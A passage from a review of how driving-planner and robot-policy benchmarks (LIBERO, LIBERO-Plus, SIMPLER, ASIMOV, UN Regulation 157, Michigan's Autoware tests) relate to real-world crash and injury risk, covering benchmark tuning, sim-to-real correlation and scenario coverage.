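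### Leading planners and simple turns

The four-second runs in WorldEngine are too short for many ordinary manoeuvres. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested six published driving models on 269 turns from HUGSIM, AlpaSim and Odyssey, three simulators that reconstruct real streets and let a model drive for much longer. On NAVSIM's turn samples, four of these models had produced successful plans in 86 to 95 percent of cases under a strict rule. In closed loop, the six models passed an average of 36 percent of turns, even though the rule was more lenient.

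Most failures involved no other car. The models typically left the road or hit something beside it, and collisions with other vehicles where the model was at fault made up about a tenth of the failures. Replays of the human drives passed 88 to 100 percent of the turns, which confirms that nearly all the turns were possible, although a replay doesn't have to interpret the simulated camera images. Gao and colleagues tested whether faults in those images, late instructions to turn or infrequent replanning explained the failures, and found that they did not.

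Gao and colleagues tested three of the models with a small heading error, turning the car by 4 degrees at the entrance to junctions it normally handled. The car then failed at between a fifth and a third of these junctions. The direction of turn that caused failures differed between models. NAVSIM contains few such heading errors because its scenes begin on or near a human driver's path.

Gao and colleagues also compared results on familiar and unfamiliar simulators. Five models, including one the team trained, had a "home" benchmark on which their developers had trained them or reported results. On average, these models passed 64 percent of turns on their home benchmark and 36 percent on the other two. Some had not been trained on the scenes in their home benchmark, but their developers may still have used scores there to choose which version to publish. A model may also suit one simulator's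 cameras and controls better than another's.

In one case, optimising for one benchmark did improve results on others. Gao and colleagues retrained part of an existing lane-keeping model on AlpaSim, including on situations the model had driven itself into. The share of turns it passed rose from 19 to 76 percent on AlpaSim. It also rose from 11 to 56 percent on Odyssey and from 3 to 47 percent on HUGSIM, neither of which they had used for training.

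In a further round of training, Gao and colleagues pushed the car off its line and trained the model to steer back. The model then recovered from 23 of 27 such pushes, compared with 14 for a copy trained for equally long without the new data. But it did not pass more ordinary turns than the copy on any of the three simulators. This is unusually clear evidence of tuning to the test, because the comparison rules out extra training time as the explanation. The harm was limited, since performance on ordinary turns did not get measurably worse.

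### From simulated failures to road risk

Experiments like these can isolate the effect of optimisation, and researchers can use them to repeat a dangerous situation hundreds of times, which no one could do on a public road. The experiments provide no evidence about drift, because the recorded scenes never change.

The scores also don't account for how often failures would happen on real roads or how much harm they would do. A simulated car that runs onto a grass verge fails the same check as one that leaves the road beside a river. Qwen-Drive's 111 road departures came from scenes that researchers had selected for being difficult, so dividing them by the distance driven wouldn't give an accident rate for ordinary driving. To estimate harm per mile, researchers would need to know how often a car meets such scenes, what lies beside the road, and how a real vehicle would carry out the software's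 plans.

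## Robots: experiments on task benchmarks and safety tests

Researchers mostly test robot arms by measuring whether they finish a task, such as putting a bowl on a plate. Many recent arms run on *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Roboticists call such a control program a *policy*. Developers have published many policies, so outsiders can run them on altered versions of the usual tests, as they can with driving planners.

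### What LIBERO measures

The most common of these tests is LIBERO, a set of 130 simulated household tasks. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) designed it to study lifelong learning, in which a robot learns tasks one after another and has to reuse old knowledge without forgetting it. In the Spatial tasks, the robot has to pick the right one of two identical bowls by its location. The Goal tasks keep the same objects in the same arrangement and change only what the robot has to do. People steered the arm through 50 demonstrations of each task. A run counts as a success once all its goal conditions are true, for example that the bowl is on the plate.

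Developers now mostly use 40 of the tasks for a simpler purpose, training a policy on the demonstrations and reporting how often it completes the same tasks. Scores above 90 percent are common, but *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the test scenes differ from the training scenes only in the objects' starting positions, by amounts too small to see. This is an unusual case of initial mismatch, because the benchmark's users introduced it when they gave the test a new purpose.

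### Moving the objects

Zhou and colleagues changed the objects' appearance and positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself and the background. They tested three well-known policies, OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5. When they moved the objects, OpenVLA and π0 completed none of the Goal tasks, and π0.5 completed 38 percent.

They also tried stranger changes to a task in which the arm puts a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When they replaced the bottle with a can of soup, the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the arm closed its gripper on the empty space where the bottle usually stood. It also fetched the dressing when the instruction was "fdsgfdsgsd". These examples don't show how often such failures occur, but they are hard to explain unless the policy had learned where to reach in a familiar scene and responded little to what was there.

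*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten policies with seven kinds of change. The table shows the success rates of three of these policies, in percent. The second policy is a version of the first without the wrist camera.

| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | π0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 97 | 95 | 94 |
| Outside camera moved | 60 | 17 | 16 |
| Arm starts in a different pose | 37 | 44 | 7 |
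| Instruction reworded | 82 | 73 | 61 |
| Lighting | 86 | 68 | 80 |
| Background | 92 | 93 | 79 |
| Image noise | 77 | 51 | 79 |
| Objects added or moved | 77 | 72 | 70 |

Some of the changes that Fei and colleagues call modest were substantial. They moved the camera up to twice as far away or rotated it up to 75 degrees around the scene.

### Memorised or only fragile?

A policy's success rate can drop even if it did not memorise the test. A policy trained with a table seen from only one angle has no data on how the table looks from another, so it may fail there even if it locates objects correctly from the usual angle. The wrist camera made a large difference when the outside camera moved, which suggests that much of that drop came from missing information.

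Changes that leave the picture clear but make the old movement wrong give better evidence of memorising. Fei and colleagues tested added clutter and moved targets separately, and found that several policies' success rates fell only a little with clutter but a lot when the target moved. When they changed an instruction from picking up the alphabet soup to picking up the tomato sauce in the same scene, success fell nearly to zero, and the arm usually reached for the soup. On the Object tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well with a blank instruction as with the original one. If each scene comes with only one instruction in training, a policy can work out the task from the picture, so training doesn't require it to use the instruction.

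The policies clearly used what they saw, but apparently often to recognise a scene and recall where to reach. When Fei and colleagues blacked out every camera image, success fell to almost nothing, but when they blacked out only the outside camera, three policies still succeeded in 43 to 67 percent of runs. Zhou and colleagues describe the policies as relying on rote memory, which is too strong if it means replaying fixed movements without using the camera images.

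The finding that policies ignore language does not hold in every test. In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) added competing content to the instructions, and OpenVLA-OFT's success fell to less than 1 percent of its normal level. This would not have happened if the policy had ignored its instructions. The studies used different trained copies and different added words, so both results may be right for the cases they tested.

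These results do not prove that work on LIBERO made policies worse elsewhere, and in one comparison, scores on ordinary and altered tasks rose together. The original OpenVLA succeeded in 77 percent of ordinary LIBERO runs and 16 percent of runs on the full LIBERO-Plus benchmark, which contains 10,030 altered tasks. The later OpenVLA-OFT, even without the wrist camera, reached 95 and 56 percent. The ordinary scores greatly overstated how well both policies would do on altered tasks but ranked the two correctly.

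### When the stress test becomes a target

Newer policies score higher on LIBERO-Plus. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 96.8 percent on LIBERO and 80.0 percent on LIBERO-Plus for a policy that had no extra training for the altered tasks. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 98.2 and 87.8 percent for another. A year earlier, the best of the ten published policies that Fei and colleagues tested scored 70 percent on LIBERO-Plus.

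Some gains in this literature come from training on the same kinds of change that the benchmark contains. Fei and colleagues generated more than 20,000 varied demonstrations with their own tools and retrained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on them. Its score rose from 68 to about 80 percent. Success with a moved camera rose from 56 to 93 percent, but success from a different starting pose rose only from 22 to 30 percent. The retraining taught the policy to cope with new viewpoints, which is useful, but did not make it reliable under all related changes.

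*Libra-VLA* (2026) reports LIBERO-Plus results separately for policies trained only on LIBERO and policies trained on LIBERO-Plus's own training set. Libra-VLA scored 79.5 percent without the extra training, and OpenVLA-OFT scored the same after being retrained on the LIBERO-Plus set. A reader who saw only the two scores would think the policies were equally adaptable.

The size of the drop also depends on who designs the changes. Chen and colleagues applied 22 disturbances at three strengths, including blurred images, delayed commands and faulty readings of the arm's own position. Seven policies that succeeded in 79 to 97 percent of normal runs succeeded in 40 to 63 percent of disturbed ones. π0.5 did best, at 63 percent. *ΔWAM* reports a score of about 86 percent for π0.5 on LIBERO-Plus, and π0.5 scored 38 percent on the Goal tasks with moved objects. The groups may have used different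 trained copies, but none of these numbers can be treated as the model's overall robustness.

The average gives equal weight to each of Chen and colleagues' 22 disturbances. Ten affect the camera image and only two affect the objects in the scene, so the average depends much more on image disturbances than on object disturbances. A robot fixed in place in a well-lit factory might rarely encounter motion blur but often encounter misplaced parts. Its owner would need to weight each disturbance by how often it occurs in that factory.

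Chen and colleagues also found that disturbances changed the order of the policies. CogACT scored 94 percent in normal runs and 58 percent in disturbed ones, while AVA-VLA scored 95 and 50 percent. With 200 normal runs each, the one-point difference there amounts to two runs. The normal test no longer distinguished the two policies, which is the usual sign of saturation, so the disturbed tests separated them rather than overturning a real ranking.

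### Task success is not safety

LIBERO's goal conditions describe where the objects should end up. If no condition mentions a glass on the table, a robot can knock it off on its way to the plate and still succeed. A robot that stops because a child's hand is in the way fails if it runs out of time. A developer who optimised only for success could therefore raise a robot's score by making it less cautious.

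The failures are also hard to interpret. An arm that grasps at empty air may do no harm, but one that fetches the soup instead of the tomato sauce would be dangerous if the containers held medicines. The sum for operational risk depends on the probability of hurting someone and the severity of the injury, but a success rate measures only the probability of finishing the task.

If a kitchen robot completes 97 percent of its benchmark tasks, that score isn't enough to show that it is safe. The experiments with LIBERO suggest that the success rate may fall when a cup is moved. The manufacturer would need to show that the robot still performs when objects, people and cameras are positioned as they are in customers' kitchens. It would also need separate evidence about what the robot does when it fails. For instance, a policy that reaches for an object that has been removed can't be relied on to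 notice a person's hand in the same place.

### Simulated and real robots

All of these results come from simulators. Researchers test whether the scores carry over to real robots by running the same policies in both settings and comparing the results.

*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) describes SIMPLER, the best-known early comparison of simulated and real robot performance. The researchers built simulated copies of two real robot set-ups. They pasted photographs of the real background behind the simulated objects and adjusted the simulated motors until the arm moved like the real one. Across six policies and three groups of tasks, simulated and real success rates had an average correlation of 0.92.

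The six policies included one from the very start of its training and another from 15 percent of the way through. A simulator needs little accuracy to tell a barely trained policy from a finished one, so this wide range probably raised the correlation. Li and colleagues warn that a correlation depends on the range of policies compared, so they added a second measure, the *mean maximum rank violation*. For each policy, it finds the policies that the simulator ranked in the wrong order relative to it and takes the largest difference in real performance. It then averages these differences over all policies. Swapping two policies with real success rates of 80 and 50 percent gives a difference of 0.30, while swapping two with rates of 51 and 50 percent gives only 0.01.

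A more recent comparison was less favourable. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) covers five current policies on nine tabletop tasks, in three simulators and on real arms. The researchers changed the scene's appearance, the layout, the instruction or the object. The table gives the correlations between simulated and real success rates.

| Simulator | Appearance | Layout | Instruction | New object | Average |
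| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VLA-Arena | 0.24 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| SIMPLER | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.09 | not tested | 0.40 |
| REALM | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.79 |

The fall from 0.92 to 0.40 does not establish that SIMPLER went out of date, because the robot, the tasks and the policies were all different. Five policies are also too few to estimate a correlation precisely. By the usual approximation, a measured value of 0.42 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.95. The real-world rates are noisy too, because each policy had only five real runs per task and type of change. The results do support the conclusion that a simulator validated on one set of policies needs checking again on the next.

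The same researchers raised REALM's average correlation to 0.88 by first training the policies briefly on simulated examples. They warn that too much of this training lowers the correlation, because a policy then fits fixed movements and its simulated score no longer reflects how well it handles change. The figure of 0.88 may be somewhat too high, since they chose REALM because it had agreed best with the real results and then measured the improvement against real results on the same tasks.

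### Letting testers choose the tasks

Tests on real robots are more realistic than simulations but slower, so most laboratories repeat a short list of tasks. In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), testers at seven universities instead chose their own scenes and tasks, ran two policies without knowing which was which, and recorded which did better. They made 612 such comparisons among seven policies.

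To check the resulting ranking, the testers also ran the other five policies on every task, for a total of 4,284 runs. The ranking from the paired comparisons was closer to this full ranking than the one from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 runs per policy. The comparison somewhat favored RoboArena, because the full ranking used tasks that its testers had chosen. Still, the conventional test was supposed to measure general ability, and it did so less well than a varied set of tasks chosen without an overall plan.

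Atreya and colleagues name Goodhart's law as a limitation of their method. They think over-optimisation is less likely for now because robots still perform poorly, and they ask later researchers to watch for it. Developers can't tune a policy to tasks that outside testers haven't invented yet, but they could tune it to what testers tend to like, such as quick and confident movement, which a bystander would not always want.

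Researchers have since tried to build simulators that match RoboArena's ranking. *RoboWorld* (2026) describes a neural-network simulator that generates what the robot's cameras would see. Its scores for eight policies had a correlation of 0.989 with the real RoboArena scores, which is very unlikely to be luck. Agreement improved as the researchers added trials across varied scenes and tasks.

Some simulators have had smaller checks against real results. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) compares simulated and real results for three policies on one task, putting a carrot on a plate. Two policies succeeded in both settings and the third failed in both. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) reports that its simulator accurately ranked eight policies in ordinary scenes, but all eight were variants of one policy.

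### A correct ranking with the wrong failure rate

Suppose three robots fail in 10, 5 and 1 percent of real runs, and a simulator estimates their failure rates at 1, 0.5 and 0.1 percent. The simulated and real rates have a correlation of exactly 1, yet the simulator understates every rate by a factor of ten. A developer could still use it to choose the best of the three robots, but a safety regulator who accepted its estimate for that robot would expect one failure in a thousand runs when the real rate is ten in a thousand.

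Simulators that rank robot policies equally well can differ in how closely they match real success rates. Li and colleagues tested seven ways of making their simulator look more realistic, using three policies that opened and closed drawers. Five of the seven had the same rank error, 0.087, but their average gap between simulated and real success rates ranged from 20 to 33 percentage points. Even the best version had a gap of about 14 points. They wanted developers to be able to tell whether a change was an improvement, which requires a correct ranking, and did not aim to match real success rates.

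Some researchers do compare simulated and real success rates directly. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 on three tasks, with simulated rates close to the real ones. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), a study of surgical robots, reports both the correlation and the bias, measured as the average of simulated minus real success rates. Errors in opposite directions cancel out in this average, so a simulator that overestimates one policy's success rate by 10 points and underestimates another's by 10 points has an average bias of zero.

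For safety, comparisons between simulated and real runs are usually limited by the small number of real runs. *PolaRiS* (2025) gives each policy 20 real runs in each of six scenes, which is a lot by the field's standards. But if a robot passed all 20 runs in one scene, its true failure rate there could still be as high as about 14 percent, by the reasoning behind the rule of three. A simulator checked against these runs can't provide more certainty about rare failures than the runs themselves do.

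### Asking robots about danger

Other benchmarks deal with safety directly. ASIMOV, which accompanies Google's Gemini Robotics models, consists of questions about which actions are safe. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) explains how ASIMOV's developers based one part of it on the National Electronic Injury Surveillance System, which collects some 500,000 injury reports a year from emergency visits at about 100 American hospitals. They used these reports to generate situations, each paired with actions that would make an injury more or less likely, and weighted the questions by how common each type of injury is.

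Hospital injury records are a better starting point than a designer's imagination, and few robot benchmarks use any record of real harm to weight their test cases. But these records cover injuries in general, and robots may hurt people in other ways. For example, falls could be the most common cause of injury in the hospital data, while trapped fingers could be the most common injury from a household robot arm. The developers also made the questions harder by having a language model add details that reverse the right answer. Harder questions distinguish better between models, but a score on them gives little indication of how often a robot would meet such borderline cases.

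The second version adds video. According to *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), the benchmark's developers used three AI models to generate the material from hospital reports and a list of operating limits, such as an instruction not to lift more than 20 kg. They intend to update the benchmark as new injury reports arrive, which would help against drift. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) reports that the second version also covers rare injuries better than the first. One of the generating models was a Gemini model. If the model that writes the questions fails to identify a hazard, a related model may well miss it too, and the test would not reveal the gap.

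In *Gemini Robotics* (2025), the ASIMOV score is the share of a model's answers that match human judgements of what is safe. Testing whether robots with higher scores injure fewer people would require following robots with high and low scores in use and counting the people they hurt.

A robot may also answer a safety question correctly and still act unsafely. For example, it may say that a knife should not point at a person, then hand over the knife blade first. The LIBERO experiments support this concern, since the policies in them often made their usual movements regardless of the instruction. Testing only a robot's answers resembles open-loop evaluation in driving, which scores a plan without carrying it out and observing the consequences.

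### Force, pressure and missing injury records

A robot can also hurt someone by hitting them. If the moving part of an arm behaves like a 4-kg mass and strikes a person at half a metre per second, its kinetic energy is ½ × 4 × 0.5² = 0.5 joules. If it stops within 5 millimetres, the average force is 0.5 / 0.005 = 100 newtons, roughly the weight of a 10-kg object. At one metre per second, the average force over the same distance is 400 newtons. LIBERO would give the slow and fast arms the same score if both put the bowl on the plate.

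ISO/TS 15066 and the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, which apply to robots that work beside people, address this hazard by limiting contact force. A test against such a limit measures something much closer to harm than task success is. But injury also depends on the kind of contact and the shape of the surface. If the arm traps a hand against a table, the motors keep pushing, and the injury depends on how soon the robot stops. A force of 100 newtons from a padded surface of 10 square centimetres produces a thousandth of the pressure of the same force from one square millimetre of blade.

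A force limit restricts how severe a contact can be, but not how often contacts happen. It also doesn't cover injuries from objects the robot drops, such as a pan of hot oil landing on someone's foot. The choice of test object can also create a mismatch between the test and the real risk, as it did with the dummy car. A robotic lawnmower that stops when it touches a rigid probe the size of a human foot might still run over a hedgehog.

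Researchers could check track tests of cars against police reports, but robot injuries are much less often recorded. A bruise from a household robot will rarely be reported, and hospital records don't include the hours that robots spent near people. Ten recorded injuries from one model in a year would mean a risk of one injury per thousand hours if the robots had worked for 10,000 hours, but one per million if they had worked for 10 million.

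## Scenario sets compared with recorded traffic and crashes

Injury records for robots are sparse, but police and researchers have recorded a great deal of traffic and many crashes. Before any system takes a driving test, researchers can use these records to check whether the test's scenarios happen on real roads, how often they happen, and which situations the test leaves out. This check can reveal an initial mismatch or drift, but not tuning, because it doesn't involve a system.

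### Where scenarios come from

Testers can take scenarios from crash records or recordings of ordinary traffic, or have a computer search for situations where the software fails.

A scenario set built from crash records gives most weight to what people do badly. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a breakdown of the human errors behind crashes: about 41 percent were failures to notice something, 33 percent bad decisions, 11 percent poor handling of the car and 7 percent related to sleep. An automated car shares the road with the people who make these errors, so crash records are a good guide to what other drivers will do around it, but a poor guide to its own mistakes. For example, nearly every human driver understands when a police officer waves traffic through a red light, so such scenes will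 rarely appear in crash records, even though an automated car might misread them every time.

Recordings of ordinary traffic mostly show driving in which nothing goes wrong. De Gelder and Op den Camp (2024), in *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, used drone videos of more than 100,000 vehicles on German motorways. They found 2,992 cases of a vehicle moving into the lane ahead of another, but in only 362 was it clearly slower than the vehicle behind and less than two seconds ahead. In 20,351 cases the vehicle ahead slowed down, but it braked harder than 2 m/s² in only 482 of them. The recordings contained no collisions or near-collisions, so the researchers had to move the vehicles closer together before their simulated drivers would crash.

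A search for failures finds hard cases quickly, but it shows how common they are only if it tracks each case's probability in normal traffic, as the method of Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha does. It can also produce cases in which no car could avoid a crash. At 15 metres per second, a car braking at 7 m/s² needs about 16 metres to stop, so a search that puts a pedestrian 10 metres in front of it will record a failure whatever the software does. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, argue that most methods for generating critical scenarios make this error, which they call false rejection. They also warn of false acceptance, which happens when, for example, a car approaches a green light at a distance and speed that let it drive straight through, so it passes the test whether or not it detected the light.

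A test made up only of extreme scenarios may also leave out the conditions in which most crashes happen. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which more than 90 percent of crashes involving automated vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. Most driving takes place in ordinary conditions, so this doesn't show that ordinary situations are more dangerous per encounter.

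### The pass line in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157, from 2021, covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car within its lane on a motorway. These systems must not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", and the regulation proposes a way to judge this in three types of scenario. In a *cut-in*, a vehicle moves into the lane just ahead. In a *cut-out*, the vehicle ahead leaves the lane and reveals a slower or stationary one. In the third, the vehicle ahead brakes.

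Testers decide which collisions are preventable by simulating a competent and careful human driver in the same situation. If the simulated driver crashes too, the collision doesn't count against the system. The regulation includes two models of such a driver, according to the survey *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023). In the version that de Gelder and Op den Camp simulated, the driver starts to brake 0.6 seconds after the projected time to a collision drops below 2 seconds. The braking then builds up over another 0.6 seconds to 7.59 m/s², roughly the limit on a dry road.

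Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second when a vehicle moving at a constant 20 metres per second cuts in 20 metres ahead. The gap closes at 10 metres per second. The simulated driver loses 6 metres of the gap before braking, about 5.5 while the braking builds up, and about 4 more before the speeds match. More than 4 metres remain, so the regulation would treat a collision here as preventable. If the vehicle cuts in only 12 metres ahead, the simulated driver hits it, and an automated system may hit it too without failing.

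The pass line therefore depends on the driver model. De Gelder and Op den Camp compared four models in simulated versions of the motorway scenarios: the careful driver, a model based on the regulation's minimum braking rule, and two research models that respond to danger earlier. The table shows how many runs ended in a collision.

| Driver model | Cut-in (3,620 runs) | Cut-out (8,190 runs) | Braking ahead (4,820 runs) |
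| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum braking rule | 349 | 195 | 2,202 |
| Careful and competent driver | 538 | 65 | 1,303 |
| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety | 266 | 21 | 6 |
| Fuzzy Safety Model | 387 | 23 | 15 |

In the braking scenario, the careful and competent driver model crashed in 27 percent of runs. An authority that used this model would excuse 1,303 collisions as unpreventable, although the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety model avoided nearly all of them. The careful driver model, as simulated, brakes too late because it does not account for the vehicle ahead slowing down.

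These counts are not crash rates for real roads, because De Gelder and Op den Camp ran each scenario ten times, reducing the gap between vehicles from 2 seconds in the first run to 0.2 seconds in the last. At 30 metres per second, 0.2 seconds is a gap of 6 metres, which is closer than a careful person would follow. They also compared the models only with each other, and they call for more research to establish a true baseline. *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2025) examines whether the regulation's two models deserve to be called competent and careful.

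### Reducing a scenario to a few numbers

Testers need to vary scenarios, so they usually reduce each one to a few adjustable numbers. For a cut-in, Regulation 157 uses numbers such as the speeds of the two vehicles and how fast the other vehicle moves sideways, all of which stay constant during the manoeuvre. To test how this simplification affects the results, De Gelder and Op den Camp simulated each recorded scenario twice, once with the recorded movements and once with the simplified ones, and checked whether the driver model failed both times.

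They summarised the agreement in an *F1 score*, the harmonic mean of recall (the share of real failures found) and precision (the share of reported failures that are real). A perfect score is 1. Suppose 100 recorded scenarios lead to failure, and the simplified versions reproduce 60 of those failures and add 20 that did not happen with the recorded movements. Recall is then 60 percent, precision is 60 out of 80, or 75 percent, and the F1 score is 0.67.

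For the braking scenario, a steady-deceleration description like the regulation's did poorly under most combinations of driver model and pass criterion. It mainly missed failures, which made the test too easy. One likely reason is that real drivers often brake gently and then hard, and an average deceleration hides the hard braking. For cut-ins, adding the other vehicle's acceleration improved the agreement. Treating the lane change as instantaneous mostly produced false failures, because the car behind had less time to react.

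For cut-ins and braking, a statistical method that condensed the recorded movements into four or five numbers generally gave the best results. But no description was best for every driver model and pass criterion. A simplification that works well for one manufacturer's software could therefore mislead testers about another's. De Gelder and Op den Camp recommend that the regulation require a justification for the chosen description that accounts for the system, the scenario and the measure of success.

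### Approval rules since then

*The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* reports that a 2022 EU regulation sets a target for the number of accidents per hour. This target is much closer to operational risk than a pass in three types of scenario. But according to the survey, it is difficult to prove that a system has met it throughout its operational design domain.

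In June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. AFP's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that countries voted twice on identical rules because two international agreements with different members will include them. Approval in one country will be valid in the others only under the older agreement, which the United States, Canada and China have not joined. The secretary of the UN working party told AFP that he expected the rules to enter into force in January 2027. *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), by the Emirati news agency WAM, gave a date about a month after the vote. AFP's date is probably more reliable because it comes from a named official. If it is correct, the rules are not yet in force in late 2026.

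WAM reports that an automated system will have to drive at least as well as a competent human, and that manufacturers will have to show this through simulation, track tests and trials on real roads. Their test environments, including virtual ones, must meet credibility criteria. Manufacturers must also undergo audits of their safety management and monitor their vehicles after sale. These requirements oblige manufacturers to defend their tests, but don't by themselves determine which scenarios to include or how much each should count. The monitoring could help with drift if manufacturers use what they learn to update their scenarios.

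### Waymo's claim of a representative set

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, described its scenario test in a 2022 paper on collision avoidance. The scenarios come from data on human crashes, the company's test driving, and experts' knowledge of the places where the cars operate. In simulation, Waymo compares its software with a model of a human driver who is unimpaired and always watching the conflict. This is a stricter standard than the average driver, who is sometimes tired or looking at a phone.

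The test includes only conflicts that another road user starts. Human crash records are a good source of these conflicts because they include many cases of people pulling out, drifting or running red lights. But automated cars can also create conflicts. Liu and colleagues give the examples of a car that lingers in another driver's blind spot and one that brakes so hard that the car behind hits it. This test would also leave out illegal passes of stopped school buses, which Waymo's cars have made.

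Waymo claims that as it adds scenarios, the set converges on one that represents the area where its cars operate. Waymo would find fewer and fewer new types of conflict if the set were nearly complete, but also if it kept looking in the same places or used categories so broad that almost any conflict fitted one of them.

Outsiders could test the claim by fixing the list and its categories on a certain date, then collecting serious conflicts from sources Waymo had not used, such as police reports and traffic cameras in the same area. They would count how many of these conflicts matched nothing on the list, and compare how often each type occurred with the weight Waymo gave it. They could then use a standard statistical method, the Good-Turing estimate, to estimate the chance that the next conflict will be of a type nobody has recorded yet. If 30 out of 10,000 recorded conflicts are each the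 only one of their type, that chance is about 0.3 percent.

Even at so small a share, the new types would account for nearly a quarter of all the harm if they were a hundred times as harmful as the others. The estimate also applies only to the roads in the records, so Waymo would need to repeat the check when it moved into a snowier city.

Such a study would require Waymo's cooperation. Liu and colleagues complain that outsiders largely cannot see the details of companies' testing protocols. Waymo's published crash rates cannot replace the study, because a low rate could also result from good software coping with situations that nobody had listed.

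### Two tests of the same software

Liu and his colleagues at the University of Michigan pair a scenario test with an estimate of the crash rate in simulated traffic. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses both to assess Autoware.Universe, an open-source program for self-driving cars, for city streets with a 30-mph limit, in daytime and fair weather.

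The scenario test has 783 cases covering 14 skills, such as following a car or turning right. The software attempts each case three times and fails a skill if it has a collision in any attempt. The researchers chose the cases by calculating how hard the car would have to brake, accelerate or swerve to avoid a collision, and comparing this with recorded human driving. A cut-in that requires braking of less than 0.27 m/s² counts as trivial, and one that requires more than 7.06 m/s² as impossible. They left out both extremes, which avoids the false rejections that Li and colleagues describe, and chose more cases from the difficult end of the remaining range.

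Autoware passed 6 of the 14 skills. It hit the simulated pedestrian in 79 percent of runs when the pedestrian stepped into the road away from a crosswalk, and it crashed in fewer than 3 percent of runs when it turned left across oncoming traffic, but each result counts as one failed skill.

For the second test, the software drove about 3,500 laps of a simulated copy of Mcity, the university's test track, among simulated human drivers who occasionally failed to notice a nearby vehicle. The researchers adjusted the frequency of these errors until the simulated crashes resembled those in Michigan's records. They then made dangerous manoeuvres near the automated car more frequent and used importance weighting to correct for the increase. Autoware crashed about once every 330 miles, compared with about once every 330,000 miles for human drivers in the records.

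Both tests would rule out using this software on public roads, partly because it crashed in roundabouts. In the scenario test, Autoware crashed in 46 percent of runs in which another vehicle merged into a roundabout ahead of it. In the simulated traffic, it crashed repeatedly in roundabouts because it did not yield to aggressive drivers when it had the right of way.

Autoware made the correct decision to stop or go at traffic lights in every run of the scenario test, but in simulated traffic it stopped in the middle of an intersection on a green light. It had predicted that a car on the cross street would keep going, because its predictions did not account for that car's red light. In another case, it froze in a roundabout after trying to steer around a vehicle that was entering. This happened only when the two cars were in a particular relative position, which a designer would be unlikely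 to include in a list of scenarios. Autoware's developers fixed the fault after the researchers reported it.

A score of 6 out of 14 also doesn't show whether a system crashes ten times or a thousand times as often as people do. The simulated crash rate does, but it depends on how realistic the simulated traffic is. The simulated human drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the records, which Liu and colleagues take as confirmation that the simulation is accurate. Since they had adjusted the drivers' errors to fit crash statistics, the match mostly confirms that the adjustment worked. It is weaker evidence that real people would behave like the simulated drivers around a car that stops on green.

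The researchers also gave Autoware the exact positions of all other road users, so the estimate excludes crashes caused by cameras or other sensors missing something. On the other hand, the simulation counted collisions at less than 5 mph, many of which are never officially recorded on real roads. Neither problem is likely to explain a thousandfold difference, but they would matter a great deal for a system whose crash rate was close to that of human drivers.

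Liu and colleagues say that randomising the traffic on each lap reduces the risk of gaming. Randomisation prevents developers from preparing for a fixed sequence of events, but developers with repeated access to the simulator could still tune their software to its traffic model, for example by learning how long a simulated driver's lapses of attention usually last.

### The same total from different passes

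*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025), which contains an earlier version of the Michigan results, also reported that Autoware passed 6 of 14 scenarios, but not the same six. This is a reason to be careful with totals.

| Scenario | 2025 result | Cases in 2025 | 2026 result | Cases in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
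| Another vehicle cuts in | Fail | 46 | Pass | 36 |
| A vehicle drifts over from the next lane | Fail | 46 | Pass | 36 |
| Automated car turns left | Pass | 53 | Fail | 91 |
| Automated car merges into a roundabout | Pass | 40 | Fail | 40 |

The number of cases changed in three of the four scenarios, so a different choice of cases may explain part of the reversal. Changes to the software or the simulator might explain the rest. A buyer who saw only the two totals would conclude that nothing had changed.

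The crash rate, the number of laps and the computing time are identical in both versions, so the crash-rate results probably come from the same set of runs. If Autoware changed between the two scenario tests, the 2026 verdicts may not apply to exactly the same software.

### Covering a list and covering risk

A *coverage measure* shows how much of a list or model a set of tests has exercised. For ordinary software, it might be the share of instructions that the tests ran at least once. For driving, Li and colleagues distinguish coverage of road layouts and traffic patterns from coverage of the positions, speeds and behaviour of other road users.

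The Michigan researchers measured coverage by crash type. They wrote in 2025 that their 14 scenarios represented 71.5 percent of crashes, and in 2026 that the 14 skills represented 63.3 percent of crashes reported in the surrounding county. For both figures, a whole type of crash counts as covered once the test includes an example of it, so a simulation of following a car in daylight covers a rear-end crash on an icy road at night. Kidd found the same problem with the old IIHS braking test, which matched most rear-end crashes in layout but very few in both layout and speed limit.

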